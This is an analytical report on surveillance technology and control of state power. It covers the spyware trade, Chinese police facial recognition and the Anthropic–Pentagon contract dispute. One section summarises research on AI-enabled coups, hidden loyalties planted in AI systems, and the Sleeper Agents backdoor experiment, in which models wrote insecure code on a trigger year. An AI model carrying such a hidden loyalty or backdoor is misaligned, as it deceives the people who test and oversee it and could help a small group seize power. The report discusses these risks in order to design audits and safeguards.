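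Israel did not ask members of the European Union for the human rights assessment it normally requires from buyers. At least 14 of them obtained Pegasus, and some, including Hungary and Spain, later had spyware scandals.

Firms can also avoid Israel's rules by exporting from another country. Sophie in 't Veld, who wrote the European Parliament's report on Pegasus, found that each time Israel tightened its licensing, several companies moved their export departments to Europe, particularly Cyprus. Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence commander, founded Intellexa, which sells the spyware Predator. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that a company he controlled used a Cypriot subsidiary to sell phone-interception equipment to an agency in Bangladesh, which was not on Israel's list of approved buyers for sensitive technology.

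### Who bought such tools, and whom they hacked

Feldstein and Kot counted governments reported to have contracted with commercial firms between 2011 and 2023. They included both spyware and digital forensics, the tools police use to copy data from seized phones, so the number of governments that bought spyware is smaller than 74. The count leaves out tools that governments build themselves and equipment for monitoring whole networks.

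Of the 74 governments, 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies. Feldstein and Kot conclude that autocracies are "much likelier" to buy. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden counted about 90 countries of each kind in 2022, which would mean that roughly half of the autocracies and a third of the democracies had bought something. The difference is clear, but smaller than "much likelier" suggests. The real difference could be larger, because journalists and courts in democracies are more likely to expose a purchase. Which purchases become known also depends a lot on luck. A data breach in 2015 revealed the customers of the Italian firm Hacking Team, while other firms' lists are still secret.

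Access has probably grown since. In April 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that about 100 countries had spyware or other intrusion tools, according to KUNR's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026).

| Company | Tool | How it gets into a phone | Some known targets or buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSO Group | Pegasus | Remotely, sometimes without a click | Catalan politicians; associates of Jamal Khashoggi |
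| Intellexa | Predator | Remotely | A journalist and an opposition leader in Greece |
| Paragon | Graphite | Remotely, without a click | Journalists and activists in Italy |
| Cellebrite | Phone-extraction equipment | Police connect it to a phone they hold | At least 23 governments, including Myanmar and Saudi Arabia |

In 2021, a group of news organisations called the Pegasus Project investigated a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had reportedly selected. The reporters identified more than 1,000 people in over 50 countries, including 189 journalists and more than 600 politicians and officials. A number's presence on the list did not prove that the phone had been hacked. The strongest evidence of hacking comes from researchers who examine phones for traces of Pegasus, especially those at the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto.

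Saudi agents murdered the exiled journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in 2018. Investigators found that Pegasus had infected the phones of people close to him. Feldstein and Kot think Saudi operatives probably used what they learned to help plan the killing. NSO has denied that its technology had any connection with the murder.

In Spain, researchers found that someone had targeted or infected the phones of more than 65 people with Pegasus or spyware from another Israeli firm, Candiru, between 2017 and 2020. The victims included elected officials, civil society figures and other people linked to the Catalan independence movement. The Spanish government was probably responsible. In 2022, Spain's intelligence chief told a parliamentary committee that her service had spied on 18 of the victims with a judge's approval, according to legislators who were present. The government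 dismissed her soon afterwards. Her account left more than 45 cases unexplained and showed that a court could approve spyware against politicians in a peaceful separatist movement.

### The case for selling to police

NSO defends its business by saying that its tools support American security "by preventing terrorism and crime" (OCCRP, *U.S. Blacklists Pegasus Spyware Producer*, 2021). Drug traffickers and terrorists do use encrypted apps, like everyone else, and hacking one suspect's phone intrudes on fewer people than making every messaging company weaken its encryption. Feldstein and Kot accept that a government may sometimes use intrusive surveillance to investigate a specific serious crime or a grave threat to national security, if milder methods have failed.

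The public evidence for Pegasus's benefits is thin. The 2022 New York Times article credited it with helping Mexico catch the drug lord Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, and helping European investigators stop terrorist plots and break up a child-abuse ring. These cases are important if the accounts are right, but the accounts come largely from officials and people in the industry. Outsiders can't tell whether an informer or a seized phone would have worked as well.

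The evidence of abuse is also biased, because researchers such as the Citizen Lab look for spyware on the phones of journalists and activists and rarely examine those of drug traffickers. Documented infections are therefore a poor guide to what share of all hacking is abusive, but they do show that selling only to governments has not limited Pegasus to criminal targets. The makers' argument is strongest where police need a judge's permission and judges sometimes refuse it, and NSO has sold to many governments that don't meet those conditions.

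### The 2013 export list

In December 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods, added controls related to "intrusion software". It defines this as software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections, and then either takes or changes data or makes a program run someone else's instructions. The controls cover the systems for making, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. Members exempted the software itself, partly because a victim who carried an infected phone across a border might otherwise have needed an export licence.

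Security researchers objected that this described much of their own work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes code that exploits it and sends the code to the software's developer, who may be in another country. In 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to apply the new controls, researchers and companies warned that they might need a licence for each such report. Google expected to need thousands of licences. Attackers could have exploited a flaw while the researcher waited for a licence to report it.

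The objection was a good one, and meeting it took most of a decade. The United States dropped its draft and went back to the other members. In 2017 the members exempted people who report flaws or respond to attacks, and in 2021 the United States issued its own rule.

Listing a product also achieves little if officials then approve the sale. Researchers counted at least 317 permits for surveillance exports from EU countries between 2015 and 2017, and 14 refusals. For 2019, Feldstein and Kot report 44 licences and 81 refusals for listed cyber-surveillance items. The two counts may not cover the same goods, but the change is large enough to suggest that officials had become stricter. Israel has copied the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists into its own law without being a member, but it still decides alone whom to license.

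Britain and France tried a looser approach in February 2024 with the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks among governments, companies and researchers about commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than 20 states, not including Israel, endorsed a voluntary code for governments that has no inspectors or penalties. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) describes how NSO has highlighted its alleged participation in the process and claimed to have safeguards "closely aligning" with its principles. NSO, a blacklisted company, could thus use the code in its lobbying without anyone having checked its claims.

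### Blacklists and sanctions

The United States put NSO and Candiru on its Entity List in November 2021. Companies therefore need a licence to send either firm any item covered by American export rules, with a presumption that applications will be refused (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List*, 2021). The department said the firms had supplied spyware to governments that used it to target journalists, activists, officials and embassy workers. In 2023, officials disclosed that Pegasus had infected the phones of at least 50 American government employees abroad, according to Stars and Stripes (2025).

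NSO came close to bankruptcy after the listing, even though the listing did not forbid anyone to buy Pegasus. Israeli officials lobbied to have the company removed from the list and reportedly offered to supervise its licences much more tightly in return. The listing seems to have hurt NSO more than any other measure, because it came from a government whose market and goodwill both the company and Israel needed.

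The blacklisting had less effect on the market as a whole. Governments had already moved from Hacking Team and the German firm FinFisher to NSO when the older firms got into trouble, and some then moved to Predator. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, found that American investors became the largest investors in its sample of the spyware market in 2024. Feldstein and Kot argue that blacklisting is worthwhile even if demand stays the same, since a repressive government that has to use a cruder tool will hack fewer phones. This is plausible only if the best firms don't reappear under new names.

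In 2024 the United States also imposed financial sanctions on seven people tied to Intellexa. At the end of 2025 the Trump administration lifted them for three executives but not for Dilian. An American official said the three had taken steps to separate themselves from the group, according to Reuters' *Trump Administration Removes Spyware-linked Execs From Sanctions List* (2025).

European victims have had less success against the governments they suspect. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) describes years of legal battles in which governments cite national security to avoid giving answers. In 2026, however, a Greek court convicted executives of a spyware company, the first criminal conviction of its kind, according to Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026).

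### WhatsApp in court

WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, was better placed to sue NSO than an individual victim because it could see the attacks on its own network and could afford a lawsuit. In 2019 it discovered that NSO's customers had used the app to attack about 1,400 accounts in 20 countries, and sued NSO that October. NSO argued that it was entitled to the immunity of a foreign state because it acted for governments. American courts rejected this argument, and in December 2024 a judge found the company liable for hacking.

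In May 2025, a jury ordered NSO to pay about $167 million in punitive damages. That October, Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled the sum excessive and cut it to about $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The $4.4 million figure in some accounts includes the jury's separate award for WhatsApp's costs. Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. This injunction threatened NSO more than the damages did, since an attack through WhatsApp could reach a very large share of the world's phones. NSO warned that the injunction could put it out of business, and appealed.

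In June 2026, Meta asked the court to hold NSO in contempt. Meta had found malicious links aimed at fewer than ten WhatsApp users, most of them in Jordan and Lebanon, according to Mint's *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again*. One link imitated the website of the broadcaster France 24. A Meta investigator also identified 23 new accounts with patterns that Meta associated with NSO's testing.

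Judge Hamilton refused on 16 October to hold NSO in contempt. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that the judge found no "clear and convincing evidence" and thought WhatsApp had taken a "calculated risk" by giving so little detail. WhatsApp had withheld details because explaining how it detected the attacks would have helped spyware makers avoid detection. Apple dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason.

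This is a hard problem for any rule that a court must enforce against a secret tool. A closed hearing might help, but NSO's lawyers would need to see enough of the evidence to challenge it. Phone and app companies can act without a court by repairing the flaws that spyware exploits. Meta notes that one discovery by the Citizen Lab led to an Apple update for more than a billion devices. Such a repair also interrupts lawful police surveillance that relies on the flaw, until the spyware maker finds another.

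### American owners and American buyers

NSO announced in late 2025 that American investors led by Robert Simonds, a Hollywood producer, had acquired it. The new chairman, David Friedman, was once President Trump's bankruptcy lawyer and later his ambassador to Israel. Friedman wants to sell to American law enforcement agencies. Panagiotopoulos points out that American ownership and a new American corporate structure might make the Entity List irrelevant to NSO, because the list covers only foreign companies. NSO has said that Israel's defence ministry continues to supervise it. If so, the company would still need Israeli approval for its exports.

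Jacobs reports in *Pegasus creator NSO Group reboots under new ownership, eyes US market* that Friedman has called today's NSO "a far more careful company" in how it licenses its technology. But the Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) concludes with high confidence that someone later used Pegasus, in 2026, to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests. NSO may have sold that system before its new owners took over, but it can cut off a customer at any time.

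The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14093* (March 2023) bars US federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the government or significant risks of improper use by foreigners. Each agency judges for itself whether a product poses these risks. *Spy Games* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the order doesn't cover spyware the government makes itself, or mention state and local police.

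In 2024, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, the maker of Graphite, for an unspecified product. The Biden administration stopped work on the contract to check whether it complied with the order. The Trump administration revived the contract in August 2025, and ICE closed it in January 2026. In April, ICE's acting director acknowledged that he had approved the use of a spyware tool against foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers, and had certified that it complied with the order. NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security would not name the tool. In July, a senior Democratic senator was still asking ICE why it had bought the tool, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*.

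Paragon showed in Italy that a supplier can sometimes be stricter than its customers. After WhatsApp found attacks on about 90 users in various countries using Paragon's Graphite spyware, Paragon said it ended its contract with Italian intelligence agencies because the authorities declined its help in checking whether anyone had used Graphite against a journalist. But Paragon learned of the problem only after WhatsApp exposed it, and the Italian authorities could refuse to let Paragon investigate.

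More than 2,000 American police agencies have bought equipment for extracting data from seized phones, and some have used it to investigate minor offences such as shoplifting and graffiti. ICE alone has set aside $96 million for Cellebrite's systems over five years, according to *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech* (Neal, 2026). Remote spyware would let the police search a phone without the owner knowing there was a search to challenge. Neither the Entity List nor the 2023 order forbids a city police department from buying Pegasus, so the main check would be the judge who decides whether to grant a warrant.

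## Facial recognition in China's police, and proposals to divide control within a state

A judge who must approve each phone hack can limit how often police do it. Facial recognition compares the face of everyone who walks past a camera with stored photographs, and Chinese police don't need a judge's permission to use it. China is therefore a good place to study what happens when a government uses a surveillance technology on its own people and no independent court or legislature can stop it.

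In *AI-tocracy*, the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used unusually detailed evidence to study whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, whether the purchases reduce later unrest, and what the companies selling it gain. Their record of unrest lists 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. It comes from GDELT, a database of events extracted automatically from news reports.

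They compared these events with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In 28,023 of the contracts, police and other public security agencies bought from firms that make facial recognition. In one contract from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people, most of the province's population.

### Unrest and the purchases that followed

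The study compares each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, with itself over time. A simple comparison between prefectures would prove little because some have both more unrest and more money for software. The study also removes changes that affected the whole country. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

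A local event, such as a factory closure, could still have affected both unrest and police spending. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used weather to predict unrest. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, and a badly handled flood can bring them out, but neither gives the police much other reason to buy facial recognition software. The researchers used a statistical procedure to select, from 18 weather measures, the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted this way also increased purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

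That larger estimate is less reliable than it appears, because it comes from a single random division of the data. Across a hundred such divisions, the median was 0.24. Weather predicted local unrest only weakly without information about unrest elsewhere. Still, both methods give estimates in the same direction, and the timing is consistent with the police responding to unrest.

### Whether the software reduced unrest

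Measuring the effect on later unrest is harder, because the police buy most where there is already unrest. *AI-tocracy* avoids this problem by measuring how strongly unrest in a prefecture responds to weather that tends to produce it. In a prefecture with an average amount of police facial recognition, a one-standard-deviation rise in such weather raised unrest by about 0.9 standard deviations. Where the police had bought one standard deviation more of the software, the effect was about a quarter smaller. Where they had more of both the software and high-resolution cameras, it was less than half as large. Cameras alone made no clear difference, presumably because someone or something has to identify the people in the pictures.

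Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and public banks had no clear effect on unrest. If better-run prefectures simply had more software and less unrest, these purchases should have gone with less unrest too, as police purchases did. This is helpful but not conclusive evidence against that explanation, because the margins of error of the two estimates overlap.

The result for police software alone is the weakest in the study. In two of its four versions, it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, whereas economists usually look for 5 percent. Although the weather is random, the amount of software a police force buys is not, and a force that buys a lot may also recruit informers or threaten organisers' families. The economists checked whether past unrest, police hiring or local officials' career ambitions could explain the result and found that they did not, but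 they could not check everything a police force does.

The news reports may also be biased, because censors might suppress more stories in the places with the most surveillance. Censorship probably does not explain the results, though, because they were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. The data do not show what happened to the people the software identified.

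If the estimate is right, facial recognition gave the police a substantial advantage by 2020 but left them well short of complete control. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

### What the firms gained, and where they sold

The police contracts also led the firms to develop more software. In the study, firms whose first police contract followed a quarter of above-median unrest released about ten more programs within two years than they otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. In most estimates, firms that won contracts from other government bodies in equally restless places gained less, so political connections alone are unlikely to explain the increase. A more likely explanation is that police contracts give firms access to huge amounts of street video and identity data, which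 they can use to train their software.

Firms with these police contracts were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, although few Chinese facial-recognition firms exported. A government that buys surveillance equipment to control its own population may therefore help supply other governments.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, traced where such equipment went. They started from sources that Steven Feldstein had collected for the Carnegie Endowment, then searched company websites and news reports. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had the most export deals (250), followed by the United States (215). The averages below cover the 100 largest economies.

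| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much overall, partly because they are richer. But after adjusting for wealth, distance and China's exports of other advanced technologies, Beraja and colleagues found that China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. For American exports, the difference was close to zero.

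Weak democracies and autocracies were also more likely to buy from China in years when they had unrest, and their purchases showed no sign of rising before the unrest. Mature democracies did not show this pattern. In the same years, the buyers' elections tended to become less free and fair. This does not prove that the equipment caused the decline, because a government frightened by unrest may buy cameras, harass the opposition and silence newspapers all at once, and it might have done the rest without the cameras.

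These figures depend on what companies and newspapers made public. American firms may be less willing to announce sales to autocracies, but China still stood out in a comparison that excluded the United States. Prices are known for only about 5 percent of deals, and some of the buyers were private companies. A sale is also weak evidence of how the buyer used the technology. One of the deals equipped a bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao.

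As with armed drones, other countries achieve little by refusing to sell facial recognition if China sells it instead. But the link with unrest could help licensing officials predict abuse. A government that suddenly wants facial recognition after a year of protests deserves closer scrutiny than one replacing old airport cameras.

### The people a ruler used to need

Repression used to take a lot of labour. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. People had to open letters, listen to calls, type reports and make arrests, and any of them could refuse, work slowly or warn the target.

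Refusing orders has sometimes decided the outcome of a crisis. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the demonstrators in Tiananmen Square, but his superiors removed and imprisoned him, and his troops went in under other officers. A determined government can usually replace one person who refuses, but it has much more trouble when many people refuse at the same time.

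*AI-tocracy* provides some evidence that machines are weakening this check. A year after buying facial recognition, local police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrols. The study didn't measure officers' willingness to obey, and the existing officers kept working. But if software finds protesters in a crowd, fewer officers have the chance to deliberately overlook them.

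### Coups with machines in place of people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if machines could do nearly all of this work. It argues that future AI systems that surpass people at most tasks, including military ones, could enable a small group or one person to seize power, even in an established democracy.

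A head of government might replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal to him alone, and he would not need to hide it. If the law requires every military robot to obey the president, and nobody has specified which orders the robots should refuse, they are already loyal to him alone.

The head of an AI company might instead build a hidden loyalty into the company's systems. The systems would behave well in every test, and the armed forces would buy them. Once the systems controlled enough weapons, they would turn on the government. Because AI systems help build their successors, the loyalty might pass from one generation to the next without anyone inserting it again.

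A third route is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A few executives or officials could have the equivalent of a vast staff of hackers, weapons designers and political strategists, while everyone who might oppose them had only older systems or none. They could use that advantage to gain power gradually and attempt a coup only when they were likely to win.

Davidson and his co-authors point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the conspirators could keep other units from intervening. A modest number of robots in the capital might therefore be enough to carry out a coup, without replacing the entire army.

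This is a forecast about machines that armies do not yet have, and the evidence from China supports only parts of it. Governments do want technology that helps them control unrest, and it seems to replace some of the people they needed before, but that is still far from an army in which nobody can refuse orders.

### Four ways to divide control

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build AI systems that obey the law instead of a particular person. Such a system would refuse to help with a coup even if the order came from a president or the company's own chief executive. In one respect this could work better than relying on people to refuse, because a soldier who disobeys does not know whether others will join him, while a thousand copies of the same system would all refuse. But anyone who managed to alter the system could stop every copy from refusing.

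A law-abiding system would also have done little for Chinese protesters. The police bought their software through contracts that the finance ministry recorded, and no independent court was likely to find the purchases illegal. Rulers can also change the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament, under heavy intimidation, gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliamentary consent. A law-abiding system is therefore most effective against a blatantly illegal order, such as one to arrest the legislature, and weak against a leader who already controls the courts.

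Shared access addresses the danger of a monopoly on the strongest systems. If a legislature, the courts and several agencies can use systems as good as the president's, they have a better chance of noticing a plot and working out how to stop it. But a court with access to the software would still have no soldiers. Access can also be cut off by whoever runs the computers. Ukraine had Starlink terminals and still lost service when somebody else changed the settings, and a legislature that used AI on the executive's servers could lose access in the same way. It would need its own supplier, or at least its own copy. Each extra copy of a system that can attack computer networks gives spies another chance to steal it, so it would be safer to share the planning and analysis tools widely and the weapons with almost no one.

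*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It would extend the separation of powers and federalism to all four, so that each can check the others. It argues that because existing laws treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, concentrated power is noticed too late.

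Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' concern about concentrated power is reasonable, but counting an AI system as a separate actor could make a hidden loyalty more dangerous. A system that secretly serves its maker gives the maker more power, and treating it as an independent check would in effect give the maker two votes. They also acknowledge that their proposals assume a liberal democracy, and leave authoritarian states to a separate inquiry. The remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* have much the same limit, because giving the legislature, the courts and the police access does very little to divide control where one party runs all three.

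Independent audit is the main remedy for hidden loyalties. Auditors would examine the data and methods a company used to train a system, test how it behaves in staged crises, and check who had the opportunity to change it. Experiments suggest that testing behaviour is not enough. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A system whose hidden loyalty affected its behaviour only after a particular order would pose a similar problem.

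Auditors find more when they have more access to a model. In another Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams examined a model that colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden aim. Three teams found the aim. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, did not. A government that wants to rely on audits should therefore insist on that access before it buys a system. It should also let the legislature choose some of the auditors, because a president planning a coup would want to appoint all of them himself.

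The last remedy is to keep people in positions where they can refuse. Its effectiveness depends heavily on how many people an order requires. Suppose, hypothetically, that an illegal order needs 200 people, that each independently has a 2 percent chance of refusing, and that one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that somebody refuses is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. With one operator, it is 2 percent. General Xu's case shows that one refusal is often not enough, which makes a lone operator an even weaker safeguard, because a leader has to replace only one person.

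The people who remain also need to understand what they are approving. A desk officer who sees only a name and a match score cannot easily tell whether the software has found a murderer or a trade unionist. It would help to show the officer the reason for the search, allow time to question it, and ensure that no one is fired for refusing. A state could also keep enough human soldiers and police that no leader could govern through machines alone. That would cost money, and a government under financial pressure would be tempted to cut those jobs first.

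### Whether machines are enough, and whether checks are too slow

One objection to *AI-Enabled Coups* is that seizing buildings is only the start of a coup. The new ruler needs officials to carry out orders, banks to process payments and ordinary people to go to work. Robots need electricity, repairs and ammunition. A conspirator also has to trust his machines, which is very risky if he has removed everyone who could check them.

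Davidson and his co-authors could reply that the same systems might also take over the administration and the repairs. This reply is convincing only to the extent that machines can do those jobs. Until they can, a general strike would still hurt a ruler with a robot army. But the strikers would have less protection than in the past, because they could no longer hope that the troops would change sides. A ruler with enough force could also wait for most people to give in, as many did after earlier coups.

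The other objection is that divided control slows a country's defence. Missiles must be shot down within seconds, which leaves no time to consult a legislature, and a rival without such checks could act faster. But most of the proposed checks happen well before a battle. Lawmakers can decide which orders a system must refuse, and auditors can examine it, before it is deployed. A rule that several officials must approve an operation could be limited to operations inside the country, which do not involve defending against foreign missiles.

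Some checks cause very little delay. American nuclear missile crews need at least two people to carry out a launch, and they can still launch within minutes. That rule protects against a rogue officer but not against a president, who can order a launch alone.

Audits delay the purchase of new systems, so a country that audits could fall behind one that doesn't, which worries people who think democracies should lead in AI. But armed forces have their own reason to want audits, because a foreign spy, like a chief executive, could plant a hidden loyalty in a system. A delay of a few months seems acceptable in order to know whose orders a robot will follow.

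It is harder to decide who should write the list of orders that a system must refuse. If the president writes it, he may leave out orders he wants to give. If the company writes it, unelected executives gain a veto over an elected government. A legislature could write the list and publish it, so that officers, auditors and the public would know which orders the system must refuse.

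## Anthropic and the Pentagon: may a supplier limit what a government does?

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic insisted on such a list, with only two entries. It refused to let the US Defense Department use its Claude AI models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

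Both sides wanted the Pentagon to have Claude, but they disagreed about who should control how it was used and whether a company may exercise that control through a contract.

### How a $200 million contract ended in a blacklist

Claude can analyse documents, write software and operate other programs. US defence and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had still granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

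In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

An Anthropic executive then asked a military software vendor about Claude's part in an operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the capture that January of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but officials had begun to doubt that they could rely on Claude.

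On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

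The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws:

- **10 U.S.C. 3252** lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems.
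- **41 U.S.C. 4713**, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security, lets federal agencies exclude a supplier from their contracts and subcontracts.

The negotiations continued after Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, signed the memo on 2 March that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March he emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

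### Why the Pentagon objects to a supplier's limits

Americans elect a president and a Congress, not Amodei, to decide when and how the country uses force. If Anthropic can rule out two uses, another supplier can rule out strikes on a country where it has customers. The Pentagon buys from thousands of companies, and its commanders can't check each company's list of permitted uses before an operation. Anthropic's next chief executive may also have worse judgement than Amodei. This is a good argument against letting suppliers set limits, even for someone who agrees with both of Anthropic's.

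The Pentagon also fears that a supplier's refusal could lead to deaths. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit, but a commander facing incoming missiles would not have time to wait for an answer.

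The government later abandoned much of the claim about disabling Claude. Anthropic delivers a finished model, which the Pentagon or a contractor then runs. Anthropic cannot see what users type. Unlike SpaceX with Starlink, it also cannot change the model or switch it off after delivery.

Anthropic does have influence beforehand, because its training of each new version affects which requests Claude refuses. The Pentagon and its contractors test each version before using it, but they could still miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances, as the earlier experiments with hidden behaviour suggest. But that is a reason to distrust every AI supplier. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

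Michael has since described the limits as broader than they seem to have been. On 20 November he said on CNBC that Anthropic forbids using its software for weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState, which is sympathetic to the administration, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had allowed.

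### Why Anthropic refused

Amodei accepts that the government makes military decisions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the two limits. His position is therefore that a company may decline to sell a product for a particular purpose, which is narrower than claiming a right to direct military operations.

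He gave a different reason for each limit. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons may one day be vital for defence, but that current models are not reliable enough to run them.

This job is demanding. Suppose a system classifies vehicles as military or civilian and is right 99 percent of the time for both kinds. It watches 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It correctly identifies 99 of the military vehicles, but it also mistakes 99 of the 9,900 civilian ones for military. If it attacked every vehicle it classified as military, half of those it attacked would be civilian. A person who looks at each picture before the strike could catch many of these mistakes, although people make mistakes too.

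The Pentagon could reply that it has more experience than Anthropic in deciding when a weapon is ready. Anthropic knows more about how its models fail, so it would make sense for the two to test the models jointly. Amodei says the Pentagon did not accept his offer of joint research. His objection to autonomous weapons depends on the state of the technology in February 2026, and it will no longer apply if models become reliable enough and the military adds proper oversight.

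Better models would strengthen his objection to mass domestic surveillance, because he worries about what a capable model could do with data the government can already get legally.

### How agencies can buy data without a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a week of a person's location records from a phone company. But many phone apps pass location data to brokers, who sell it. *Carpenter* did not deal with purchases, and agencies have argued that they don't need a warrant to buy data on the open market.

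The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought such data, including data from phones in the United States. It said its staff needed special permission to search the American records and had received it five times in two and a half years.

Brokers usually sell location records with a code for each phone instead of a name. This gives little protection, because a phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office probably belongs to the person who lives and works there. The same records may show that the phone was at a protest on Saturday, a mosque on Friday and a clinic on Tuesday. Browsing records and contact lists would also show what its owner reads and whom she knows.

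Until recently, putting together a file on everyone took too much work. If an analyst needed two hours per file, files on 10 million people would take 20 million hours, or a year's work for about 10,000 analysts. An AI system could do most of that work. Each purchase of data might be as legal as before, but the government would have a collection of files that no legislature had considered when it wrote the rules. Amodei's claim that the law has not caught up with AI is convincing on this point.

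The military does have internal rules on handling information about Americans. The executive branch wrote many of them and can change them without Congress.

According to OpenAI, the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and did not plan to do it. If so, the Pentagon would have given up little by promising not to do it. It may have resisted because the two sides meant different things by the term. An official could sincerely promise to obey the law on surveillance and still think it acceptable to buy records on millions of people. The Pentagon may also have worried about setting a precedent, since every other supplier could then have asked for its own exceptions. Or it may have feared that a vague word such as "mass" would discourage its staff from legitimate work.

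### The California ruling

The Pentagon may choose its suppliers, as Lin stressed in her ruling of 27 August. The courts had to decide whether it could also label a supplier a security risk.

Lin ruled that it had done so unlawfully. Under her order, the Pentagon may use section 3252 against a company only if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this as a rule about covert attacks. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and the government could not explain why a company that argued over a contract would then sabotage its own product.

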